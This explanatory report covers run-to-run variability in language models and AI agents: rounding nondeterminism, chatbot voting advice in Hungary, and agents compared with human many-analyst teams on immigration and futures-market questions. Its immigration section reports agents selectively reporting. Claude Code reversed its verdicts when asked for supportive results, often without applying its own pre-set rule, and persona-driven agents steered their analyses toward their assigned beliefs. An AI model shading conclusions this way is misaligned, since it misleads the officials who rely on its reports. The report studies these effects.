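A fixed random seed doesn't guarantee the same answer, because it fixes the random draws but not the probabilities. Suppose the software chooses "adopt" for any draw below 0.70 and "reject" for any draw above it, and the seed produces a draw of 0.6999. If rounding lowers the probability of "adopt" to 0.6998, the same draw selects "reject". *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these shifts in probability across several models and GPUs, and found that they were significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible for those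 close to 0 or 1. Rounding is therefore more likely to change a recommendation when the model gives both options a substantial probability.

Over longer periods, the provider may also update the model or change the software and hardware behind it. A user who returns a month later with the same prompt and seed may be using a different model under the same product name. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) note in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, that for this reason some commercial services offer a seed setting but promise only their best effort at repeatability. They also point out that the model may receive different text even if the user's question stays the same. For example, a chatbot that searches the web may find a page on Monday that was not there on Sunday. The resulting change is not strictly sampling variation, because the model received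 a different prompt.

### Running a model locally

A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep the model, seed and software fixed. This prevents unannounced updates but does not, by default, prevent rounding differences. Thinking Machines Lab notes that vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running open-weight models, still give varying output at temperature zero on a user's own hardware. If several officials use the model at once, their requests are also processed in batches of varying size.

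One remedy is to make the software split each sum the same way whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a setting that does this. In 50 trials, a small model given the same prompt in batches of varying size produced three or four different outputs with the normal settings and one with the new setting. A harder test produced up to 18 different outputs with the normal settings and again only one with the new setting.

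The setting made the model about 34% slower on average. When LMSYS released it, the setting did not yet work with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, and it needed further changes to work with models spread over more than two GPUs. Those limits would have excluded many of the largest open-weight models. A year later, *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reported that programs for running models had begun to adopt this approach.

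Commercial providers have less reason to adopt it. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable output forced its whole batch through the slower arithmetic, which cut the system's total output by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that this slowdown may be why the technique is largely confined to debugging and verification.

Another remedy is to use a number format that keeps more digits. Yuan and colleagues tested four small models at temperature zero with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With the 16-bit format that most services use for speed, one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the combinations, the most extreme result. With a 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation in the 16-bit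 format was about one point.

A fully repeatable run may still give different output on another system, because a different type of GPU or a new software version can change the arithmetic. An outside auditor who wanted to recreate a ministry's analysis would ideally use the same hardware.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic output altogether, arguing that variety in a model's answers is essential to how it works. Policy advice can be both varied and repeatable, because LMSYS's setting also works at temperatures above zero, where each seed gives its own repeatable answer. A ministry could run a question with 20 different seeds to see how far the answers differ, and keep the seeds so that an auditor could reproduce them. Running one seed 20 times should give the same answer each time, so it would only test whether the software works.

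### Voting advice in Hungary

People who use a chatbot's website usually cannot control the seed, temperature or version. For *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), the campaign group Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) tested what this meant for voters during Hungary's 2026 election campaign. Researchers gave the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini lists of views that exactly matched the positions of particular parties. They then asked either which party the user should vote for or what percentage of the views matched each party. They put each question to each chatbot ten times for each of five lists, which produced 200 answers.

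The preliminary report covers the lists for the governing party, Fidesz, and its main challenger, Tisza. The table shows the results when the researchers asked for voting advice.

| Chatbot | Party whose views the user held | Runs that picked that party | Runs that discussed parties not standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Fidesz | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| ChatGPT | Tisza | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini | Fidesz | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
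| Gemini | Tisza | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

ChatGPT's advice to the Fidesz supporter is the clearest case of a changing recommendation. It picked Fidesz in five of the ten runs, so the flip rate was 50% regardless of what the other five contained. Two runs of this prompt would differ at least half of the time, compared with an average of 15% in the German voting study.

ChatGPT's failure to recommend Tisza is a different problem, because it happened in every run. So is the factual error of discussing parties that were not standing, which appeared in nearly all the answers. Both are consistent with a model relying on old information about Hungarian politics, though Liberties did not test for a cause.

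The percentages varied too. Given the same list of Fidesz views, ChatGPT estimated a 25–35% match with another party, MSZP, in one run and a 60–70% match in another. These ranges don't overlap, so each understated how much the estimate varied between runs. The chatbots often warned that no exact calculation was possible before giving figures.

Ten repeats are enough to reveal a serious problem but not to measure it precisely. If a chatbot gave a different answer in one run out of ten on average, all ten answers would still be identical about 35% of the time. Liberties campaigns for stricter regulation of these systems, so it has a stake in the findings, but it published its prompts and had two researchers code the answers independently.

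Liberties published a fuller study on all five lists in July 2026, according to MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026). Simon writes in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, a summary for Liberties, that identical questions sometimes received very different answers and that the list of parties often changed. Tisza won a two-thirds majority, and Liberties does not claim that the chatbots affected the result.

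### Facts that change from day to day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found fewer changes when it asked about public information. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, then assessed repeated answers to 22 of the questions. Topics ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable. Full Fact describes clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

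Several of the other faults were factual errors. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and some described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Someone who followed such an answer about an entitlement could lose money.

Full Fact's measure of consistency also covers more than sampling variation, because it includes changes over time and changes when the question is reworded. Over ten weeks, a provider may update its model or the facts may change, so some changes in the answers may be improvements. Most of these questions have a correct answer, so the results are weak evidence of how often a chatbot would change its recommendation on a disputed policy.

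### Newer and larger models

The 2026 evidence does not show that newer or larger models are generally more consistent. Cui and Alexander tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three companies. Two of the smaller ones, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 3, had the clearest failures to finish the task, but a model that finishes more often can still give different results each time. The Open Data Institute, a research organisation, found that smaller models often answered questions about British public services roughly as well as large ones, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

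*Beyond Reproducibility* found similar amounts of numerical variation in all the models it tested. It attributes differences in the models' benchmark results mainly to token probabilities and answer length. A small model can therefore be very consistent when its answers are short and high-confidence.

Some newer models could be less repeatable because they generate more text. Suppose rounding has a one in 10,000 chance of changing any given token. An answer of 500 tokens would then change about 5% of the time, and one with 10,000 tokens of working about 63% of the time. Yuan and colleagues found more variation in two models trained to write out long reasoning than in two of similar size that answered more directly. On the larger set of mathematics problems, the length of a reasoning model's answer typically varied by thousands of tokens across the 12 hardware settings, while its overall accuracy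 varied by only one or two percentage points. The models could evidently reason quite differently and still score about the same. However, individual answers can change even when the overall score is stable, and many policy questions, unlike mathematics problems, have no single correct answer that different lines of reasoning can reach.

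## Immigration and support for social policy: human teams and AI agents on one question

Running a prompt again shows how much the answers vary by chance, but not whether the prompt pushes all of them in one direction. It might do so if the user mentions a political opinion or asks for evidence that supports a plan. Researchers have tested both on whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits, a question that divides politicians. Human teams had already analysed the same survey, so the AI agents' results can be compared with theirs.

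### Seventy-three human teams

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) coordinated 161 researchers in 73 teams, which each tested the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy. The data came from the International Social Survey Programme, a long-running survey in many countries. It asks whether the government should be responsible for jobs, health care, support for the old, support for the unemployed, housing, and reducing income differences. The organisers added immigration figures for 31 mostly rich countries. Teams could measure immigration as a stock (immigrants' share of the population) or as a flow (the net change in the stock).

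The organisers removed some common reasons for skewing results. Every team that finished became a co-author whatever it found, and each had to submit a plan before running its models. All the teams began by reproducing a 2014 study by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan that had found no general effect.

Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 estimates, which ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Just over half were not statistically significant. About a quarter were significant and negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 17% were significant and positive. The teams gave 89 verdicts in all, with 16 teams judging the stock and the flow separately. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 verdicts, supported it in 23 and concluded that the data could not test it in 12. If these were runs of a model, the flip rate would be 39%.

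Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the disagreement. They catalogued 166 decisions, such as which countries to include and which statistical model to fit, and used the 107 most common to model the estimates. The research design explained 2.6% of the variance, the researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%, and about 95% remained unexplained.

Some of the rest may come from decisions too small to record. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found several such decisions when they asked AI agents to reproduce Brady and Finnigan's study. The published description did not explain how to treat the code 999,996, which stood for "no answer" in the income data, or how to match education categories between survey years. The agents handled these details differently from run to run, and the number of respondents in the analysis varied by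 up to about 1,000. When the agents had only the description of the methods, they matched the direction and significance of 69% to 78% of the published results, but almost never the exact figures. With the original code, they reproduced the figures exactly.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the human teams had tested several hypotheses, because they could combine different measures of immigration with six measures of support. For example, immigration could reduce support for housing aid without changing support for pensions. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. A minister who asks whether immigration undermines the welfare state puts an analyst in the same situation,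 and the analyst has to decide what the question means.

### Researchers' views and their estimates

Before analysing the data, the researchers stated whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between these views and the results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the same estimates and found one. In standard deviations of support for social policy, the average estimate was 0.014 for the 31 pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for the moderate teams and −0.019 for the nine anti-immigration teams. Adjusting for the researchers' disciplines, experience and team size widened the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams from 0.033 to 0.085.

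The original analysis missed this link, they argue, because it held the teams' design choices constant. Doing so hides the effect of researchers' views if those views influence the results through the design choices. It is like testing whether a road-safety course prevents accidents by comparing only people who drive at the same speed, when the course works by getting people to slow down.

Five choices accounted for 68% of the adjusted gap, or 54% with a different measure of a team's views:

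- whether to combine the survey questions into one scale
- whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow
- whether to use a multilevel model for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest average estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. However, these figures may overstate the role of the five choices, because there were 58 combinations and only 71 teams. When only one team uses a combination, the average is that team's own result.

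Researchers dispute whether the link exists. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that a coding error effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the link. When they corrected the error, the link was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that the claim of a coding error is "simply false" and that their conclusions need no correction. Even in Borjas and Breznau's own figures, the evidence is weak, because so few teams opposed immigration and the gap is large only after the adjustment for discipline. The human results are therefore an uncertain benchmark for bias in AI.

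### A stated belief and a request for support

Nobody can assign political views to researchers at random, so the human data cannot show that views cause results. With AI agents, an experimenter can change one sentence of the prompt and keep everything else the same. Alizadeh and colleagues did this with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5). Each agent analysed the immigration question 20 times under each of three prompts.

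The default prompt described the data, the task and an earlier study that had found no general effect. It instructed the agent to write a plan before any analysis and warned against tuning the results. The second prompt added that the agent was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. The third instead instructed the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

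Under the default prompt, the agents' results broadly resembled those of 20 randomly chosen human teams. Most estimates were not significant (77% for Claude Code, 61% for Codex and 59% for the human teams). But only 4% of Claude Code's estimates were significant and positive, compared with 19% of the human teams'. The agents' methods also differed from the human teams'. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern European countries, compared with 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's. None of the agents' specifications matched a human one on all 174 choices that Alizadeh and colleagues compared.

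Stating a belief in the prompt hardly changed the estimates. For both agents, the average was −0.008 under the default prompt and −0.007 with the anti-immigration belief. The agents seemed to choose somewhat different methods when given a belief, but no single change was statistically detectable, and together the changes did not shift the estimates in either direction. In the experiments by Bertran and colleagues, personas did change the results, but mainly when they told the agent to search for supporting evidence.

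Asking for supportive results greatly changed Claude Code's verdicts but had little effect on Codex's. The table shows how many of the 20 runs supported the hypothesis under each prompt.

| Agent | Default | Stated belief | Request for supportive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Codex | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Claude Code's estimates barely changed, even though its conclusions reversed. On average, 18.7% of the estimates in a run were significant and negative under the default prompt, compared with 26.0% when the prompt asked for supportive results, and the margins of error overlapped.

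The verdicts could change even when the estimates did not, because an agent has to reduce the many estimates in a run to one conclusion. Under the default prompt, Claude Code averaged 53 estimates per run and Codex 18. An agent can set a rule in advance, such as supporting the hypothesis only if at least four of the six survey questions show a significant negative effect. Without such a rule, it can take the same estimates and stress that most of them are negative, even if few are significant. In one run, Claude Code concluded that the hypothesis was supported because 16 of its 18 main estimates were in the predicted direction. Human verdicts are also only loosely tied to estimates, since in the original study the share of a team's tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in verdicts.

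Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's reversal mainly to missing rules. Eleven of its 20 plans contained an explicit rule under the default prompt, compared with eight under the request for supportive results. Missing rules can't fully explain the reversal, because 18 runs supported the hypothesis under that request and only 12 lacked a rule. At least six of the eight runs with a rule must have supported the hypothesis, while no run with a rule did so under the default prompt. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell further, from ten to two. A rule in the plan is therefore a weak safeguard unless someone checks that the agent applied it.

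Repeating the prompt would not have exposed the problem. Claude Code's verdicts had a flip rate of 10% under both the default prompt and the request for supportive results, because 18 of 20 runs agreed in each case, but the two majorities reached opposite verdicts. An official who saw all the estimates might have noticed that they gave the hypothesis little support, but one who read only the conclusion would not.

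Most of the evidence for this split between estimates and verdicts comes from one agent on one question. The prompt also explicitly asked for selective reporting, so Claude Code was following an instruction. Codex received the same instruction but mostly kept its original verdict, which suggests that agents differ in how readily they comply.

### Opposing beliefs and one chosen result

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that assigning an AI agent a belief can change the estimate it reports. They ran Claude Code with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and gave each agent one of two personas. One was a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought immigration undermines support for redistribution. The other wanted more relaxed laws and thought immigration might even increase support for social programmes. Both personas came with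 the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously and no instruction to look for a particular result.

There were twenty agents with each persona, and each agent worked in ten rounds. In every round it ran ten specifications, reviewed the results and decided what to change. After 100 specifications, it chose one as its main finding.

The pro-immigration agents tended to report positive effects and the anti-immigration agents negative ones. The average gap was 0.020, or two percentage points of public support for every one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population. Miao and colleagues put the gap between human teams at 0.028, so the AI gap was 72% as large. The 72% is a rough comparison because Miao and colleagues sorted the human teams by whether the teams had expected the hypothesis to be true, while Borjas and Breznau sorted them by their views on immigration law.

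A test with scrambled data gives stronger evidence that the agents' choices produced the gap. Miao and colleagues randomly reassigned the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which broke any real connection with the survey answers. Agents with the two personas still reported opposing results, with a gap of 0.008.

The agents' records show that the gap between the two personas developed after the first round, in which their average results were nearly identical. The gap grew as the agents saw their results and decided what to try next, and grew further when they chose a main finding. In one case, two agents got almost the same small negative estimates from a simple analysis and responded differently, though either response would look reasonable in a report. The anti-immigration agent recorded the estimates as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration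 agent suspected that they reflected other differences between countries and adjusted for those in the next round.

How the agents measured immigration mattered most. Specifications that used the stock of immigrants tended to give negative estimates, while those that used the flow tended to give positive ones, and the pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using the flow. This supports Engzell's point that the measures amount to different hypotheses. However, the gap persisted under a more precise question, when every agent had to estimate the effect of the immigrant stock on a single scale that combined the survey questions.

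Miao and colleagues found similar gaps on three other questions: whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. Across all four questions, a different AI model reviewed 160 reports for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy, and passed 137 (86%). Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field also judged 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of these analyses (78%).

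These pass rates are only moderate evidence that the analyses were sound. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, and the AI reviewer matched their majority on 28 of the 40. But the AI reviewer passed the two sides of each question at similar rates, so poor work on one side does not explain the gap. The reviewers saw a summary of one specification, much as the reader of a published article would, and could not tell that the agent had tried 99 others.

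### Why the two AI studies differ

Alizadeh and colleagues found that a stated belief did not change the average estimate, while Miao and colleagues found a clear gap. Their experiments differed in several ways.

| | Alizadeh and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a check on GPT-5.4 |
| Comparison | Anti-immigration belief and no stated belief | Anti-immigration and pro-immigration beliefs |
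| Procedure | A plan, then the analysis | Ten rounds, each revised after the last |
| Estimate compared | Average of all estimates in a run | One estimate chosen by the agent |

Two opposing beliefs should produce a larger gap than one belief and a default. If each belief moved the estimates equally far from neutral, one belief alone would produce half the gap, 0.010 instead of 0.020. Comparing single chosen estimates should widen the gap further than comparing averages of all the estimates in a run, because averaging dilutes the effect of choosing. But these two differences probably don't explain the whole discrepancy. By the tenth round, the average estimates across all specifications had already moved apart between Miao and colleagues' personas, before the agents chose anything.

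A more likely explanation is that Alizadeh and colleagues' agents had to write a plan before they ran any analysis, and then carry it out as written. Miao and colleagues' agents were in much the same position in the first round, when results barely differed between personas. Both studies may therefore show that a stated belief has little effect on the estimates until an agent can see its results and revise its methods in response.

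The prompts may have contributed too. Miao and colleagues told their agents to recall their perspective at the start of every round, and the personas encouraged them to trust their own judgement about which findings mattered. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents had information about the earlier null result, which may have kept their conclusions close to it. They also had to cover all six survey questions, whereas Miao and colleagues' agents could choose a main finding about just one. The newer models may also be harder to influence. Miao and colleagues found a gap with both models they tried, but neither study ran the other's models.

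An experiment that varied these features separately could distinguish between the explanations. It would give the same model an anti-immigration belief, a pro-immigration belief or none, and randomly assign each run to a fixed plan or ten rounds of revision. For each run, it would record the average of all the estimates and the estimate the agent chose. If the averages differed by assigned belief only with ten rounds, the search procedure would be responsible. If the chosen estimates differed by belief but the averages did not under either procedure, the cause would be how the agent selected its estimate. Repeating the experiment with the models from both studies would show whether the assigned belief affects newer models less.

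An easier first step would be to use the existing records. Miao and colleagues also ran 20 agents with a neutral persona on the immigration question. Comparing all of those agents' estimates with all of the anti-immigration agents' estimates would come close to repeating Alizadeh and colleagues' comparison.

### The m-value

Since a reviewer who sees one specification cannot tell how an agent came to choose it, Miao and colleagues propose a measure of how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. They call it the m-value, short for "multiverse value". A p-value takes the analysis as fixed and measures how surprising the result would be across different samples of data. The m-value takes the data as fixed and measures how extreme the result is across different analyses:

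m(t₀; Π) = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}

Here, t₀ is the reported result. Π is the reference distribution, which gives the probability of choosing each reasonable analysis, and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from it. The m-value is twice the share of results at or below the reported one or twice the share at or above it, whichever is smaller. If 2% of the analyses gave a result at least as low as the reported one, the m-value would be 0.04. A result at the median would have an m-value of about 1. If analysts reported random draws from the reference distribution, 5% of their m-values would fall below 0.05.

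Nobody has a complete list of reasonable analyses, so Miao and colleagues use AI agents to generate a sample. They call this method the Agentic Bootstrap, after the ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. For the immigration question, it had three steps:

1. Sixty agents, 20 each with a pro-immigration, an anti-immigration and a neutral persona, ran about 100 specifications each and recorded all of them.
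2. An AI review removed those with serious errors, which left 4,392 of the roughly 6,000 specifications.
3. Miao and colleagues located each reported result among those 4,392.

The agents' work cost about $100, and the same reference set can serve for any number of reported results on the same question.

Miao and colleagues compared results by their Z-statistics, which are estimates divided by their standard errors. Values above about 2 or below about −2 usually count as statistically significant. The middle 95% of the reference set ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so analyses that had passed review could support either a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one.

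For the estimates themselves, the corresponding interval across analyses was 0.040 wide, about 2.8 times the average width of a single analysis's 95% confidence interval (0.014). If immigrants' share of the population rose by five percentage points and the effect grew in proportion, the single-analysis interval would span seven percentage points of public support and the interval across analyses would span 20. An official who saw only the single-analysis interval would greatly underestimate how uncertain the answer was.

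Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 estimates by human teams. One estimate, from an anti-immigration team, had a Z-statistic of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03, meaning that about 1.5% of the agents' specifications gave a result at least as negative. Overall, 13.5% of the human estimates had m-values below 0.05, well above the 5% that random draws would produce.

Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. Another possibility is that the human teams used legitimate methods that the agents did not. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of statistical model absent from the reference set. Most of the human teams also had less need to select among their estimates, because they submitted many, whereas each agent in the main experiment had to choose one.

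An m-value depends on which agents and personas generated the reference set. Suppose that 1% of the anti-immigration agents' specifications, 2% of the neutral agents' and 4% of the pro-immigration agents' gave a result at least as high as a reported one. With equal numbers of each, the m-value would be 0.047. Without the anti-immigration agents, it would be 0.06, and the result would no longer be flagged at a threshold of 0.05. Miao and colleagues rebuilt the reference set with Codex and found that, for 93% of the human estimates, the two sets agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05. This suggests that the choice of model makes little difference, but it does not test the choice of personas.

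The instructions also matter. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) point out in *ForkSCOPE* that Miao and colleagues told their agents to vary seven predefined kinds of choice, and argue that fixed lists can miss real choices and so understate uncertainty. The same instructions could also make the reference set too wide, because they pushed the agents to try methods that few analysts would report. On other data, AI runs may agree more closely than experts do, as they did on trends in a futures market. Ordinary expert results would then look extreme.

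A result with a small m-value isn't necessarily wrong. An analyst could get a very small m-value for a correct result by avoiding a mistake that most analyses in the reference set shared and the AI review missed.

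## Trends in a futures market: when AI runs agree with each other but not with experts

When researchers asked a model about trends in a futures market, its runs kept using the same few methods. On several questions, their results fell within a much narrower range than those of 164 teams of human experts, and their typical answer differed from the experts'. AI results varied more on immigration, where some agents had instructions to vary their methods.

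### 164 teams and six trends

In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) gave 164 research teams the same 720 million trade records from 2002 to 2018. The trades were in futures on the Euro Stoxx 50, an index of large euro-area companies. A futures contract commits two parties to a trade at a set price on a later date. Each team had to estimate the average yearly change in six features of this market and test whether each feature had changed.

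The teams could calculate some features almost directly, such as clients' share of the volume, because the records showed whether each trade was for a client or for the exchange member's own account. For others, such as market efficiency, the teams first had to decide what to measure.

The estimates differed widely. The median estimate for market efficiency was a fall of 1.1% a year, but one team reported a rise of 74,491% a year, which pulled the average up to 446%. Because of such outliers, Menkveld and colleagues measured the spread with the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the estimates. For market efficiency, the middle half ran from −6.2% to 0.5%, a range of 6.7 percentage points.

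Menkveld and colleagues call this range the nonstandard error. It comes from differences in the teams' methods and would be zero if they all used the same method, whereas a standard error reflects only the sampling of the data. For market efficiency, the median standard error was 2.5 percentage points, which corresponds to an interquartile range of about 3.4 points. The actual interquartile range between teams was twice as wide.

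The teams underestimated how much they would disagree. The organisers asked them to predict the standard deviation of the estimates and paid some of them for accuracy. On average, the predictions were 72% too low.

### One question, 1,440 paths

In an efficient market, prices already reflect what traders know, so past price changes do not help to predict the next one. Prices then follow a random walk. A team could measure departures from a random walk with autocorrelation, which is how closely each price change is related to earlier ones, or with a variance ratio, which compares the variance of price changes over long and short periods. In a random walk, this variance grows in proportion to time, so five-minute changes should have five times the variance of one-minute changes. A ratio far from five would suggest that prices are partly predictable.

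Menkveld and colleagues identified seven main choices that a team had to make to estimate the trend in market efficiency:

- whether to drop the first and last half hour of trading (two options)
- whether to drop the weeks in which contracts were settled (two)
- whether to keep extreme values, remove them or cap them (three)
- whether to analyse the measure by day, week, month or year (four)
- whether to estimate the trend with a straight line, the average percentage change or the average change in logarithms (three)
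- whether to use autocorrelation or a variance ratio (two)
- which of five pairs of time intervals to compare, from seconds and minutes to days and months (five)

Multiplying the options gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 1,440 possible paths from the data to an estimate. Most of the paths that teams took were unique to one team. The choices could also change the direction of the answer. Almost all analyses comparing short intervals, such as seconds and minutes, found that efficiency had declined. About half of those comparing days with weeks or months found that it had improved.

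### 158 runs of one model

Albert Menkveld, who helped coordinate the human project, later repeated it with AI. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) obtained 158 results from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They gave the model the human teams' instructions and a description of the data, but not the trades themselves, which were confidential. The model wrote code, which the researchers ran on their own computers. If the code failed, they sent the model the error message and it tried again.

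The table compares the AI and human estimates, with medians as yearly changes in per cent and interquartile ranges in percentage points. The realised spread is roughly what the other side of a trade earns once the price has had time to move. A market order is an instruction to trade immediately at the best available price.

| Feature of the market | AI median | Human median | AI range | Human range |
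|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.2 | −1.1 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Realised spread, market orders | −0.2 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.7 | −3.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Realised spread, clients | −0.8 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Share of client trades made with market orders | 0.5 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 21.4 |

Huang and colleagues describe the AI results as generally less dispersed, but this is clearly true of only three of the six questions. The AI range was about the same as the human one for clients' realised spread, slightly wider for the realised spread on market orders and five times as wide for client market orders. Some narrowing was also to be expected because the AI results all came from one model, which makes them more like 158 fresh attempts by one researcher than the work of 158 researchers.

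The AI runs agreed most closely on clients' share of volume, where at least 80% found a fall of about 3.7% a year. Only about a quarter of the human teams found a fall of 3.5% or more. A regulator that investigates when the share falls by more than 3.5% a year would therefore investigate based on the large majority of AI runs, but not based on most of the human analyses. It could not tell from the low flip rate among the AI runs that most experts had reached a different answer.

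The wide range of AI estimates for client market orders probably reflects mistakes. A tenth of the runs reported that market orders' share of client trades rose by at least 120% a year. A share cannot more than double every year for 17 years unless it starts near zero. One possible cause is that the field identifying these orders covers only part of the period. Code that counted the missing entries as zeros could produce a large rise that never happened, and GPT-5.2 could not look at the data to check.

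### The same few methods

To find out why the results differed, Huang and colleagues compared the choices made in the AI runs with those made by the human teams. The teams had described their choices in a questionnaire. For the AI runs, a separate GPT-5.2 process read the code and classified each choice. The table shows some of the choices for market efficiency.

| Choice | Human teams | AI runs |
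|---|---|---|
| Estimated the trend with a straight line | 36% | 100% |
| Removed or capped extreme values | 34% | 0% |
| Dropped the start and end of the trading day | 24% | 0% |
| Analysed the measure by day | 32% | 1% |
| Analysed the measure by year | 45% | 75% |
| Compared daily with monthly price changes | 10% | 67% |

GPT-5.2 was free to choose differently in each run, but it chose a straight line every time. It also did so for clients' share of volume, for which 35% of human teams chose a straight line. Huang and colleagues tried three other OpenAI models, which made broadly similar choices.

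Huang and colleagues then calculated what each path would give if every other detail were standardised. For market efficiency, the median was an improvement of 3.5% a year for the AI paths and a decline of 4.8% a year for the human paths. The medians were also further apart for clients' realised spread and clients' trading revenue than for the two simplest questions, on clients' share of volume and client market orders. For the realised spread on market orders, however, they were identical. The method for estimating the trend contributed most to the gap on market efficiency. These figures exaggerate the practical disagreement, because the medians that AI runs and human teams reported were only 0.9 points apart. Menkveld and colleagues had also found that the standardised estimates predicted individual teams' reported results poorly.

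The standardised estimates also suggest that mistakes widened the AI range for client market orders. Their interquartile range was zero on that question, so the wide range in the actual results must have come from details of the code that the classification did not record, rather than from the main choices.

The differences don't seem to come from weak human work. Eight human teams ranked in the top quarter on all three measures of quality: researchers' credentials, code reproducibility and reviewers' ratings. Their medians were close to those of all 164 teams, although eight is a small sample. The human project may also have been in GPT-5.2's training data. The model could not complete passages from the published paper when given the first half, which is some evidence against memorisation. Memorising the human methods would most likely have made its choices more like the human ones.

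### When the experts are wrong

Huang and colleagues define an "AI error" as a departure from the human results, but they do not assume that the human results are right. At least one common human method was seriously flawed. Among the teams studying market efficiency, 58% estimated the trend by averaging percentage changes, which can give very wrong results over short periods. If a measure halves one day and doubles the next, it ends where it began, but its daily changes of −50% and +100% average +25%.

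This method distorted estimates of the trend in market efficiency downward. Menkveld and colleagues found that its median estimate was about −23,000% a year with daily data, −200% with monthly data and −4.6% with yearly data. They attribute the gap to Jensen's inequality, a mathematical result about averages of nonlinear quantities. Fitting a straight line or averaging the changes in logarithms avoided this problem.

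GPT-5.2 never averaged percentage changes, so part of its narrower range came from avoiding a bad method. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would welcome this kind of AI error. In a later presentation, they describe the models' statistical methods as more robust than the human teams' and call some departures "benevolent".

Other AI habits are harder to judge. Leaving extreme values in the data is right if they record real market events and wrong if they come from faulty records. In every run, GPT-5.2 chose to keep them without seeing any trades, while the human teams could look at the data before deciding. A comparison with experts can therefore identify an unusual habit, but someone still has to examine the method to decide whether the habit is a fault.

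### 150 agents on another market

Agents that can inspect the data might vary their methods more. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, tested this with 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents explored more than 7 billion records of trades and price quotes from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares. They ran their own code and corrected it. Gao and Xiao isolated the agents from one another because some had looked at each other's work in trial runs.

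The six questions resembled those in the human project, but no human teams analysed these data. The experiment therefore shows how much the agents differed from one another, not how close they came to experts.

The agents disagreed most about trading volume. Of the 150 agents, 90 measured it in dollars and found that it had risen by about 6% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found that it had fallen by about 5% a year. Both can be true, because a rise in share prices can outweigh a fall in the number of shares traded. The interquartile range across all the agents was 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that used the same measure it was no more than 0.25 points.

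All 150 estimates of the trend in volume were statistically significant, even though some showed volume rising and others showed it falling, so looking at significance alone would not have revealed the disagreement.

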